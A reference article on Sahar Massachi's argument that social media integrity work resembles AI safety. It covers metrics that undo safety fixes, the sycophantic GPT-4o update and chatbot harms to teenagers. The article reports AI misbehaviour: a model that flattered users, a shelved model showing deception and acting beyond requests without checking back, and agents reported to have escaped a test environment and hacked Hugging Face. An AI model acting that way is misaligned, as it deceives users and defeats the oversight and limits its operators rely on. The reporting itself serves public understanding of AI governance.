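# Sahar Massachi on what social media integrity work teaches AI governance

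## Sahar Massachi, the Integrity Institute and integrity work

Sahar Massachi is a software engineer who worked at Facebook from 2016 to 2019, mostly on teams that dealt with elections and political abuse. In 2021 he co-founded the Integrity Institute, a think tank whose members have held similar jobs. Integrity work is the effort inside a technology company to reduce harm and abuse on its product, through feature design and post ranking as well as moderation. Integrity workers include engineers, data scientists, policy writers and investigators. Most of the industry calls the field trust and safety, a name people often associate with content rules and their enforcement.

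In 2023 Massachi argued that people trying to make artificial intelligence safe do much the same work as social media integrity workers. His comparison covers generative AI, which is software, such as chatbots, that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images or other material and produces new material of that kind on request. It also covers AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits its developers intend. Massachi came to both subjects from social media, and his reasoning starts from what he did and saw there.

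### From Wikipedia's fundraising to civic integrity

Massachi ran the data for Wikipedia's fundraising and founded two startups before joining Facebook, according to his biography at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society. He joined Facebook in early 2016 on a growth team, which worked to attract and keep users. In *Governing the Social Media City* (2021), a talk at Berkman Klein, he recounted that he soon found the civic engagement team and "demanded" to join it. That team helped people register and vote and, between elections, talk to their elected officials. New members swore to do what was right for people rather than what was right for the company. He remembered it as something like "working for a nonprofit inside a corporation".

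The job changed after the 2016 US presidential election, when Russian efforts to influence voters through social media became a scandal. Facebook started an election integrity team, later renamed civic integrity, to fight political misinformation, hate speech and attacks on elections. In a report for the news site Protocol, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Integrity Institute*, Issie Lapowsky described Massachi as one of the team's earliest members. He worked on a dashboard for monitoring Alabama's 2017 special election and later worked in Facebook's election "war room".

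Massachi called this period intellectually productive and said that researchers with doctorates in the social sciences had more weight on the team than engineers did. He also told Lapowsky that integrity workers had to "jump through a lot more hoops than normal product work". In the 2021 talk, he credited Facebook with employing, to his understanding, far more integrity workers than anyone else. He warned the same audience that his account was based on one firm and that a speaker from YouTube would have given a different talk. That caution applies to most of what he has said about technology companies in general.

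Massachi left Facebook's civic integrity team, spent a few months on ordinary database engineering, and then left the company, according to Julia Klein's early 2022 profile for Brandeis University, *A Kinder, Gentler Web*. In the summer of 2020 he became a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, where he began to explain publicly what his old team had been doing.

### What an integrity team does

In *How to save our social media by treating it like a city*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Massachi (2021) described integrity work as systematically stopping "the online harms that users inflict on each other". In his talk, he had assigned harms that a company does to its own users to ethics, and harms that outsiders do to users to security. Integrity work does borrow from security the habit of viewing a product as a system with loopholes that somebody will find. But an attacker doesn't need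 to break into a server, because he can do harm by using ordinary features at a scale the designers never planned for.

Massachi attributed this to the lack of physical limits online. Laws and manners developed among people who can be in only one place at a time and can't easily change their faces. On a social platform, one person can, at no cost, run a thousand accounts or post within an hour in 400 groups that each have tens of thousands of members.

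A content moderator would handle that last case post by post, deciding within seconds whether each one breaks a rule. An integrity team looks at the rate of posting instead, so nobody has to decide whether the posts are true or hateful. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to post in hundreds of groups in an hour, so the product can let the first posts through as usual and then, past some threshold, restrict each further post more than the one before. The restriction might be a delay, a lower place in other people's feeds, or a temporary lock on the feature, which Massachi called a speed bump.

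The obvious way around a speed bump is to open more accounts, so Massachi proposed what he called a driving exam. A new account would have to wait a while, or build up some goodwill, before it could use the features most open to abuse. He expected spammers to pass, and running three fake accounts would still be manageable, but running hundreds or thousands would be too much trouble. A gay teenager hiding from his family could still keep his pseudonym.

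The respondent at his talk, a computer scientist from Mozilla, asked who else such hurdles might shut out. She gave the example of real-name rules, which had put some users in danger. Massachi answered that the hurdles should start low and rise only as someone does more of the thing that is open to abuse. This is a good answer for ordinary users, but less so for, say, a volunteer who posts polling hours in sixty local groups on the eve of an election and looks, by rate alone, like a spammer. Massachi accepted that a small fraction of people would be inconvenienced, but in the essay he did not estimate that fraction or how much spam a speed bump would stop. His main evidence was the success of spam filtering in email, which is encouraging, but email is a different product.

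Integrity work also involves ranking, the software process that decides which posts a user sees first. In *Applying Industry Integrity Experience to Tech Reform* (2023), an interview with George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics, Massachi said integrity workers spend their days on questions such as how much weight to give a retweet. If the software treats every reshare as strong evidence that a post deserves a wider audience, the posts people share in haste will spread furthest. Massachi told Brandeis University's magazine that sharing lets a lie spread very fast "before the truth can catch up" and shows people things from sources they never chose to follow. He suggested phasing out or severely limiting reshares. A milder version would stop Twitter users from retweeting a retweet.

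A team with an idea like this would normally try it in an A/B test, a randomized trial that compares users who get a product change with users who do not. The team gives reshares less weight in one group's feed, leaves the other group's feed unchanged, and compares the two after some weeks. The result depends heavily on what the team measures. A company judges the changes made by all its teams by a company metric, usually a measure of growth or engagement, the industry's word for measured user activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. A change that slows the spread of hoaxes may well lower the number of shares, and Massachi complained that at Facebook the numbers at the top of every test result measured growth and not integrity.

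Massachi thought good design had limits. In the *MIT Technology Review* essay, he wrote that closing a loophole always hurts the people who profit from it, and that some of them complain loudly enough to frighten a company into backing down. He called this the stakeholder trap. He wanted to keep moderators but have them work more like detectives, tracing how an attack was organized and which loophole it used, and reporting their findings to the rest of the company. He told IDDP in 2023 that companies would increasingly use AI to review posts in bulk, but that attackers would use their own AI to get around the rules, so platforms would still have to change what they reward.

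### Why he prefers the word "integrity"

Massachi explained his reasons for the name "integrity" in an October 2022 podcast interview, which the Berkman Klein Center quotes in *All Tech Is Human Library Podcast Series #15*. The word made him think of the structural integrity of a building. It also suggests that the problem is people abusing a system, which calls for studying behavior and actors "as opposed to just content". He associated "trust and safety" mainly with content moderation and policy staff, and "integrity" with design and product. He also had doubts about both words in the older term. He said that perhaps platforms should act in more trustworthy ways before they ask for trust, and that perhaps the aim is a healthy democracy more than a safe user.

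The contrast has some basis in how others talk. Jackson (2025), in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, described trust and safety as the people who "develop, oversee, and enforce" social media policies and community guidelines, which leaves out the engineer who changes the weight of a reshare. But integrity work and trust and safety aren't separate professions, and using the word "integrity" reflects a preference for starting with design. In *Mission & Vision*, the Integrity Institute treats trust and safety, anti-abuse, community safety and several other names as labels for one kind of work, and it now advertises its own members as trust and safety experts. Massachi conceded in 2021 that "integrity design" was a term he was still "fighting to be used". Integrity work also still involves content, since the Institute's list of integrity problems includes hate speech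 and disinformation, which nobody can recognize from posting rates alone.

### The Institute

Jeff Allen, the other founder, is a former physicist who worked as a data scientist at Facebook. He left at the end of 2019 with the idea of an integrity team that would belong to no single company, according to IDDP's *Navigating Data Integrity and Digital Policy*. He and Massachi began talking in January 2021, held a retreat for prospective members that July and launched the institute publicly in October, while internal documents released by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, were in the news. Their opening letter, *A note from our Founders*, called the new body an "open-source integrity team" that would make expertise previously kept inside a few companies available to everyone, including small platforms that could not afford such a team.

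Massachi had recruited members with a memo on what was wrong with social media and how to fix it. When people told him they agreed with 80 percent of it, he invited them to argue about the rest in public. Eleven members had joined by the launch, with experience at nine platforms between them. By June 2023 the Integrity Institute counted more than 210, from over 40 platforms. It now describes its members as professionals from 23 countries who have worked at more than 80 companies. They include engineers, researchers, product managers and policy specialists, some of whom still work at platforms. Every member affirms an oath to put the public interest first and tell the truth about the work. Foundations and individual donors fund the Institute, which says in *About Us* that their support keeps it independent of technology companies' money.

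The Integrity Institute influences governments through briefings and written advice. Over 30 members contributed to its guides on how platforms should handle elections, and the Institute reported that the European Commission cited them in guidance under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. In 2024, by the Institute's own count, 45 of its experts commented on nine proposed pieces of regulation. Allen reported in the Institute's *Get To Know Our New Interim ED and New Board Members* that it also briefed the US Senate on child safety that year, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on illegal content. The Commission's citation is the strongest evidence of influence here, because it shows a regulator using the Institute's material. The number of experts consulted shows that the Institute had access to regulators, but not whether its advice changed any rules.

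"We're not advocates; we are scientists," Massachi wrote in *A big announcement*, his farewell letter to the members. Taken literally, this is too strong. The Institute regularly recommends things to regulators, and in the same passage Massachi called its members partisans for a "shared diagnosis of how to fix the internet", which is itself a position. The word "scientists" is also a problem, because members promise to keep their confidentiality agreements with employers, and those employers own the experiments that taught them most. Outsiders often have to take the members' conclusions as expert testimony, without the data. In their 2021 letter, the founders more modestly hoped to turn opinions born of experience into "something more like a science". The slogan makes better sense as a rule that members explain how platforms work and what tends to help, and do their campaigning elsewhere.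 Massachi followed this rule himself, writing that his plans to support US democracy and elections had to stay outside the Institute's "methods and positioning".

Massachi left the Institute's leadership in the spring of 2024 but remained a member. In *Important news from Integrity Institute*, Allen announced that he would continue to lead its research as part of a new leadership team. The Institute's later documents, including most of its members' writing about AI, are therefore not evidence of Massachi's opinions.

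The Integrity Institute says on its blog, *What We're Thinking*, that posts represent their authors' individual thoughts and not the views of the Institute or of any employer. This applies even to posts by board members, two of whom co-wrote a recent post on the constitution of Claude, the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model should behave. Formal submissions, by contrast, do represent the Institute. In March 2024, while Massachi was still its executive director, the Institute answered a US Agency for International Development consultation on AI in its own name.

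## Why company metrics can undo safety work

Massachi's complaint that growth numbers headed every test result at Facebook is part of his larger theory about why integrity work is hard to keep in place. He set out the theory in a short post that began as a series of texts to a friend. People kept asking how to make sense of feeds and algorithms, and he suggested starting with the metrics the companies themselves use to do so.

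### The hill-climbing argument

Each team at a large platform has its own metrics to improve, but the company metrics, which Massachi called "growth" for short, count in every team's tests. Engineers adjust a setting slightly, run an A/B test, and keep the change if growth goes up. This process is called hill-climbing. Massachi compared it to a slow version of machine learning, in which a program keeps adjusting many numbers until no small adjustment helps. He thought the process shaped the whole product, including the design of its features and the ranking of posts.

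After years of tuning for growth, a product's settings are at or near the point where growth is highest. Almost any change will then lower growth somewhat, including one an integrity team proposes to reduce harm. Massachi acknowledged that this isn't necessarily true of every fix.

Even after an integrity team wins the internal argument and ships its change, other teams may undo it. The change leaves the product's metrics slightly below their peak, so every other team can improve its results by reversing the effect. An engineer working on notifications, for example, might try a dozen variants, one of which happens to cancel the integrity fix. That variant will look best in the test, so the engineer ships it and may never learn that the earlier change existed. Massachi believed that such reversals were often unconscious, and concluded that "organizational design needs to be part of the discussion".

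The argument also assumes that growth and harm tend to increase together. The briefing slides *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* (Massachi, 2022) base this on a 2018 statement by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement will therefore tend to rank borderline posts higher.

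Massachi called the result a gravity well. If a platform bans one tactic but still rewards whatever gets attention, users will look for another tactic. He applied the same idea to the people who build the platform. When a company rewards its staff for raising engagement, they struggle to ship anything else, and those who succeed must then stop their colleagues from accidentally reversing the change.

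### A worked example

A small calculation shows when the pressure from company metrics to undo safety work is weak and when it is strong. The calculation is this reference's, not Massachi's, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an integrity team moves one setting, such as the weight of a reshare, a distance d from the value that is best for growth. Growth changes little near a smooth peak, so the move reduces growth by about ½kd², where k measures how sharply the peak curves. Suppose also that the move reduces harm by about hd. With k = 2 and h = 1, a small fix and a large one compare as follows.

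| Size of the fix (d) | Growth lost (½kd²) | Harm removed (hd) | Growth regained by moving back 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The large fix removes five times as much harm as the small one but reduces growth by twenty-five times as much. It is also harder to defend, because the reward for undoing a fix is about kd per unit of movement, or 0.2 after the small fix and 1.0 after the large one. An ordinary A/B test might not detect the gain from reversing the small fix, but several teams could easily stumble on the gain from reversing the large one.

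Under these assumptions, an integrity team does better to spread its effort across several settings. If the settings don't affect one another, moving five of them by 0.1 each removes as much harm as moving one by 0.5, but reduces growth by only a fifth as much.

The calculation fails where a hard limit sets the peak. Suppose an app already sends as many notifications as the phone's operating system allows, and would grow faster if it could send more. Growth is still rising with notifications at that limit, so even a small fix reduces growth in proportion to its size. With a slope of 1, a shift of 0.1 lowers growth by 0.1 instead of 0.01, and undoing a small fix restores as much growth per unit as undoing a large one. Some fixes, such as deleting a feature, have no small version. A product that has not reached its peak may also have room for changes that both raise growth and reduce harm.

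### City planning and changing the gravity

In his *MIT Technology Review* essay, Massachi compared a social platform to a new city and integrity workers to its planners. Content moderators in this city act as police, judges and juries at once. He thought they could not fix it by themselves, just as traffic police could not make roads safe without lane markings, speed limits or lights. A planner would work on the roads first. His two main examples were driving exams and speed bumps, and he also listed limits on group size, reputation systems, a label showing which "neighborhood" a speaker comes from, and a less powerful share button. Cities also build libraries and farmers' markets to create a sense of community, which punishment cannot do.

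The comparison between platforms and cities is weakest on ownership. A city's planners work for a government, and a road contractor can't remove a speed bump just to get commuters home sooner. On a platform, a speed bump is a setting that keeps growth below its peak, so any team with a growth target may end up removing it. Massachi recognized this problem. He called integrity work "a public service trapped within private entities" and wanted the public to press companies directly, or to persuade their workers, advertisers or lawmakers to force them to act. On Streetsblog California's *Talking Headways Podcast* (2022), he likened integrity work to organizational behavior, the study of how people act inside organizations, which is a more useful comparison for the problem of accidental reversals.

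In his slides, Massachi proposed to "change the gravity" by changing the metrics themselves, so that the system rewards good behavior. This applies to staff as well as users, because he thought a company's top metrics drove everything else. His model was Google Search, which publishes criteria for high- and low-quality pages and ranks pages by estimates of quality, including the expertise and reputation behind them.

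His evidence that this works better was thin. He compared a finding that 2 percent of results for conspiracy-related searches were misinformation with a figure of about 1 percent for Facebook as a whole. The Facebook figure came from Zuckerberg and covered every kind of post, while the search figure covered only the queries most likely to return misinformation.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

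The Integrity Institute later worked on this remedy in more detail with Pinterest and the University of California, Berkeley. They studied non-engagement signals, which are evidence of quality, other than user activity, that a platform can use to rank content. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* describes two main sources of these signals: in-app surveys and independent quality assessments, usually by people who label posts by hand.

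*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the research paper from this collaboration, drew on a day's discussion among 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Its authors include Jeff Allen but not Massachi. Its main measured results come from Facebook and YouTube, not Pinterest. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely users were to call them "worth your time" in a survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In another Facebook analysis, a model that learned from users clicking the X to dismiss a post cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 percent.

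These gains are useful, but the tools are crude. A platform can survey only a small fraction of its users, so it has to predict how the rest would answer. One platform reported that such predictions typically correlated with people's real answers at only about 0.2. Ranking changes also rarely changed broad measures such as well-being enough for a normal experiment to detect.

Two other experiments in the paper bear directly on the hill-climbing argument. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality posts, such as clickbait and pages built to show ads. After a month, this group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more impressions (posts shown to users). That fits Massachi's account well, since the protections slightly reduced activity at first and removing them would have looked good in an ordinary test. But after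 two years, the group was less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

Companies usually test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. So some of the conflict Massachi described between integrity and growth is a conflict between growth this month and growth next year. Even a company that cared only about growth could reduce this conflict by running longer tests. Longer tests won't help with harms that never drive users away, such as harms to people who don't use the platform.

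The paper also reports that most large platforms already give quality substantial weight in ranking, so some fixes do survive. Massachi's post names no fix that other teams undid by accident. His account of how it happens is plausible, and the 0.4 percent shows that the temptation exists, but we can't tell from either how often teams give in to it.

### A sycophantic chatbot

OpenAI provided a well-documented example in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

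OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. During one stage of training, reward signals score the model's responses to a prompt, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score highly. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

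This is close to the accidental reversal Massachi describes. People working on other improvements weakened an existing protection while the company's metrics looked good. OpenAI's automated evaluations were generally positive. In an A/B test, which tracked ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

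The match isn't exact, because the misleading signal was approval and OpenAI did not describe a growth target behind it. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, but it is more like Facebook's "like" button than a survey that could replace engagement metrics. Surveys usually sample users at random, whereas only people who feel like rating an answer click the thumb. In an early post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI also corrected the problem very quickly. It could see within days that something was wrong, which would be harder if a model became slightly more agreeable in each of ten updates.

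Afterwards OpenAI promised to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It had previously used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. The promised change is the kind of organizational design Massachi called for, because it keeps good user numbers from overriding some people's judgment.

### One shelved model and one dropped promise

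OpenAI did block a launch in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns researchers had raised in internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

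OpenAI had said in 2025 that problems such as deception should be able to stop a release, and here deception helped to stop one. The company had commercial reasons to go ahead, since both it and its rival Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI had also recently paused much of its model development for two weeks after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, Seetharaman reported on September 1. A company may apply its safety standards more strictly in the weeks after such an incident than it would otherwise.

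In February, Anthropic had loosened a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from 2023 that tied each level of model capability to required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

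Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It also said that governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. In a remark to Time magazine quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, questioned making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it describes as nonbinding and grades its own progress on them. It also issues risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances.

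Massachi's mechanism explains this case poorly. Anthropic announced the change and argued for it, rather than removing the promise by accident while improving something else. The pressure Kaplan described came from other companies, so reorganizing Anthropic could not have removed it. The case does resemble the worked example in one way, because a promise to pause acts as a hard limit, and loosening a hard limit even slightly brings a gain when the limit binds.

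Anthropic may well be right that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones will set the pace. But almost any company with competitors could use that reasoning to justify almost any retreat, which is one reason to want external audits as a check. These events are also a poor basis for ranking the two companies' safety, because OpenAI made a decision about one finished model, while Anthropic changed a general rule about future ones.

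### Whether a different business model helps

Social platforms make most of their money from advertising, so they profit from users' time and attention. AI companies also sell subscriptions and business services, so they might have less reason to chase engagement. Allen discussed this question in August 2025 with the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, in *Can AI break the engagement trap?*. According to the newsletter's summary, he thinks regulatory pressure and transparency "still matter most". This puts the main remedy outside the company, whereas Massachi, in his post, looked for it in the company's own organization. In their 2024 paper, Allen and his co-authors suggested that AI could make quality ratings cheaper and let users tell a feed in plain words what they want. But they called that part of their discussion speculative, and a company would still need a reason to use such tools.

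A 2025 commentary in The Japan Times argued that subscriptions lead companies to build useful products, because that is what people paying about $20 a month want. But it also warned that subscription revenue has a ceiling and that advertising was the obvious next step. The GPT-4o episode is another reason for caution, because ChatGPT already had paying subscribers when its users' ratings pushed it toward flattery.

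Companion apps, which sell conversation with an invented character, are a harder case for the hopeful view. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that developers built these apps to keep users attached and paying. One developer said the aim was to "just maximise engagement", and he put average use of his app at about 30 minutes a day. A companion app subscription renews only while the user stays attached, so it rewards nearly the same thing as advertising does.

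Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had indefinitely halted its "adult mode", saying it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people. That counts against the idea that AI companies will always take the most engaging option. But Newser also called the project a "side quest", so OpenAI may have halted it as much to save effort as to protect people.

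Business customers probably change the incentives more than subscribers do. The person who signs the contract is often not the person chatting with the model, and an employer gains little from an assistant that flatters its staff. But a business that counts finished tasks may come to prefer an agent that presses on over one that stops to ask permission. Such a metric could reward going beyond instructions without checking back, one of the faults Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra. This is a guess about what customers might encourage, not about how OpenAI trained that model.

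## Whether AI safety is the same kind of work

Massachi based his account of metrics on what he saw at a social media company. He turned to AI in early November 2023, in the Integrity Institute newsletter *LA-Bound. AI In The News. What Next?* Britain had just held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the White House had issued an executive order on AI, and a group of foundations had announced how much they would spend on the subject. Massachi asked where the institute's members fitted in, and answered that "AI safety people are our people."

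### Two comparisons

Massachi first compared AI alignment with tuning a social media feed. In both jobs, he wrote, people tweak "a complex system that no one fully understands", and their metrics show only a little of what each tweak does. They also have to watch for tradeoffs and for emergent properties, meaning behavior nobody designed that appears only when all the parts run together.

This describes the engineers' situation well. An engineer who lowers the weight of a reshare can't tell from the code what millions of people will post next month, and an engineer who adds a reward signal to a chatbot's training can't tell how the model will answer someone who is angry or frightened. Both have to make the change, measure what they can and worry about effects they may have missed. A feed team could easily have had a failure like OpenAI's sycophantic update, in which several changes that looked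 good separately did harm when combined.

He then compared chatbot safety to content moderation. Staff look through many conversations, build systems to detect the ones going badly, deal with people who try to get around those systems, and repeatedly improve the systems. The counterpart of the spammer is the user who writes jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to break its rules.

A recent Anthropic release works much like Massachi's driving exam, with an application in place of a waiting period. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions. In the general version, Fable 5.2, classifiers (programs that sort requests) block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and another Claude model answers instead. Organizations can apply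 through verification programs for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

Anthropic also sometimes blocks innocent people, a long-standing problem in moderation. In early testing it recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and it said the safeguards were just as robust. Robustness is harder to check than the number of blocks, because a harmful request that gets through doesn't appear in the count.

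Massachi also argued, in an email to foundations, that alignment "uses the same skills and often literally the same workers" as integrity work. He said he had been surprised by how much alignment work his members already knew how to do. He was raising money at the time, and the part of the email he published didn't say how many members worked at AI companies, so the argument depends mostly on the similarity of the tasks.

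### What he heard from OpenAI

Massachi's best evidence was a 2023 conversation he had with two OpenAI employees as a guest host of the Institute's podcast. The Integrity Institute's episode notes, *GPT4*, describe Dave Willner as OpenAI's head of trust and safety. Willner had earlier run community policy at Facebook and Airbnb, where he built the teams that wrote the rules for users. Todor Markov, a deep learning researcher with a degree in statistics, built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Willner's career fits the claim about "the same workers", but Markov seems to have come to the job through machine learning.

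In the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, Massachi concluded that both men were "indeed integrity workers". They dealt with tradeoffs, quality and users who tried to defeat their designs. They had to monitor text, but found it more useful to think about bad behavior and bad actors, which is also why Massachi preferred the word "integrity". Their questions ranged from how to make a strange and powerful system behave at all to how to stop DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, from drawing penises on launch day.

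Massachi then went further and said that OpenAI's alignment researchers were integrity workers too, because alignment is "about structure, tradeoffs, incentives, and so on". He had much less evidence for this claim. Willner and Markov were well placed to speak about moderating a chatbot, but neither man's job, as the notes describe it, was to shape the aims of the model itself. Massachi's description of alignment is also broad enough to fit unrelated fields, such as tax policy.

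Some Institute members had already concluded from this overlap that integrity workers should join AI development early, while a product could still change, and act as a layer between developers and society. Mehta, Amos and colleagues argued for this in *Why AI May Make Integrity Jobs Harder*, which they wrote in a personal capacity after a group session in April 2023. They complained of "post-hoc safety", in which a company releases a model and leaves its users to test it. They also wanted executives to train and invest in integrity staff for this work, instead of adding AI to the staff's existing workload or sending the moderation of models to countries with cheap labor. The essay gives no example of a product that such early advice had improved.

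In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) was more specific about what joining early would involve. Vykhrest, who had worked on TikTok's safety teams, wanted developers to ask at the idea stage who was vulnerable and what the worst case would be, and then write safety requirements into the product's specification, such as that a system must get the user's approval before going further. That requirement would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to check back with users. Getting a trained model to obey the requirement reliably is harder than writing it. This is the problem of alignment, where Vykhrest acknowledged that advanced models raise "novel technical challenges".

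### Old fixes for AI-made fakes

Massachi's newsletter also addressed readers who were worried about bots, misinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, often of real people. He told them that "the very same tools" his members already recommended for social platforms would work on these problems too. That could be true even if AI safety is quite different from integrity work.

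For spam, this is mostly right. A speed bump works by counting posts, regardless of who or what wrote them, so it slows a flood of machine-written posts just as well. The driving exam works less well now, because a chatbot can earn goodwill by making friendly small talk through a thousand accounts. A chatbot can't shorten a waiting period, so platforms may now do better to rely on time than on goodwill.

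Massachi thought AI would help the defenders as well, but he told IDDP in August 2023 that "the solution can't be AI", because better automated moderation would not remove the need to change incentives.

In the summer of 2024, Institute members Motyl and Gurley applied similar reasoning to elections in *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks in Tech*. They argued that creating false content was never the hard part, and compared a deepfake that nobody distributes to a misleading map carved on the wall of a desolate cave. They thought the real danger was social platforms that spread divisive posts and had laid off many of the people who protected the 2020 US election.

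Motyl and Gurley relied on examples. Most of that year's 65 or more national elections were over, and many of the most influential pieces of media had shown real events, such as the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's disastrous debate. Trump was falsely claiming that AI had enlarged the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies, and they suggested that such false accusations were perhaps more noticeable than real AI fakes. They also cited a survey in which 47 percent of US voters said they sometimes saw election content they thought was AI-generated, though this measures voters' suspicions rather than how much of the content was AI-generated.

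However, how famous a fake becomes is a poor measure of the harm it does. A cloned voice telling voters in one county that their polling place has moved could change a close local race without making national news. The two main examples are also American, and Motyl and Gurley themselves warned that platforms protect people less well in countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. They wrote before the US vote, so we can't use their article to judge whether the pattern held in the elections of 2025 and 2026.

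Before the 2024 campaign, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published an essay with a better-documented example of the same mechanism. An AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing could have had the same effect. The picture spread because the account that posted it had a blue check on Twitter, which made it look like a news organization, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reshared it.

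But the essay also noted that studies had found no meaningful effect of Russian social media accounts on attitudes or voting in 2016. This complicates the case for both sides of the election dispute. If a foreign campaign can spread on a large platform and still change so little, Motyl and Gurley's "real" risk may also be smaller than they thought.

Other fakes do harm without spreading. The Knight essay describes a voice-cloning scam in which an employee transferred 220,000 euros because he thought his boss had authorized it. A speed bump on a social platform would not have slowed that call. Sexual deepfakes can devastate someone even if only a few people see them, and by one count 96 percent of the deepfakes shared online in 2019 were pornographic. Massachi's old tools help when people post such images publicly or in bulk, but they do little about a threat sent to one victim.

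Another, newer problem with treating distribution as the bottleneck is that chatbot companies can reach a large audience without a social feed. About half of American adults and 64 percent of teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey quoted in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). If a chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline for registering to vote, it creates and distributes misinformation in one step.

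### When the product does the talking

A feed mostly arranges what other people have written, whereas advanced AI systems, in Vykhrest's words, "actively generate, decide and act". So when a chatbot writes something harmful, there may be no abusive user to find, and the only person hurt may be the one talking to it.

Massachi's definitions conflict on whether preventing harm by a chatbot is integrity work. In 2021 he left harms that a company does to its own users to ethics, which would include a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. But in 2023 he counted watching for bad conversations as integrity work. The later, broader view is better. His theory of metrics already blamed companies for the behavior they reward, so the line between harm by users and harm by the product was never very firm.

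The Institute's staff and members took up private conversations in a 2025 review of research. Jay, Davis and colleagues introduced it in *AI Chatbots and Youth Mental Health* by reporting that 70 percent of US teenagers used ChatGPT and 15 percent used it for some form of companionship. They called chatbots "major players" in the teenage mental health crisis. These figures measure how many teenagers might be exposed to harm, but not how many are harmed. The medical associations they cite declared a national emergency in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots may have made the crisis worse but did not start it.

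*Safeguarding youth and adolescents in the age of AI chatbots*, from the digital mental health network eMHIC, summarized the Institute's main concerns as over-reliance and a blurred boundary between real and artificial relationships. The Institute wanted chatbots to add to human contact and professional care without replacing them.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) went further, rating the risk to teenagers as "unacceptable" after tests of several leading chatbots. It reported that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, five times the figure that Jay and colleagues gave for ChatGPT. Part of the gap is probably because Common Sense Media counted emotional support and conversations about mental health as companionship.

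Common Sense Media also found that the chatbots handled explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm better than before, but still could not safely deal with the full range of mental health conditions. One would expect this from a company that moderates message by message, because an explicit statement is easy to catch, while a growing dependence may consist of hundreds of messages that each look harmless. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services likewise connected the most worrying reports with sustained, longer-term use.

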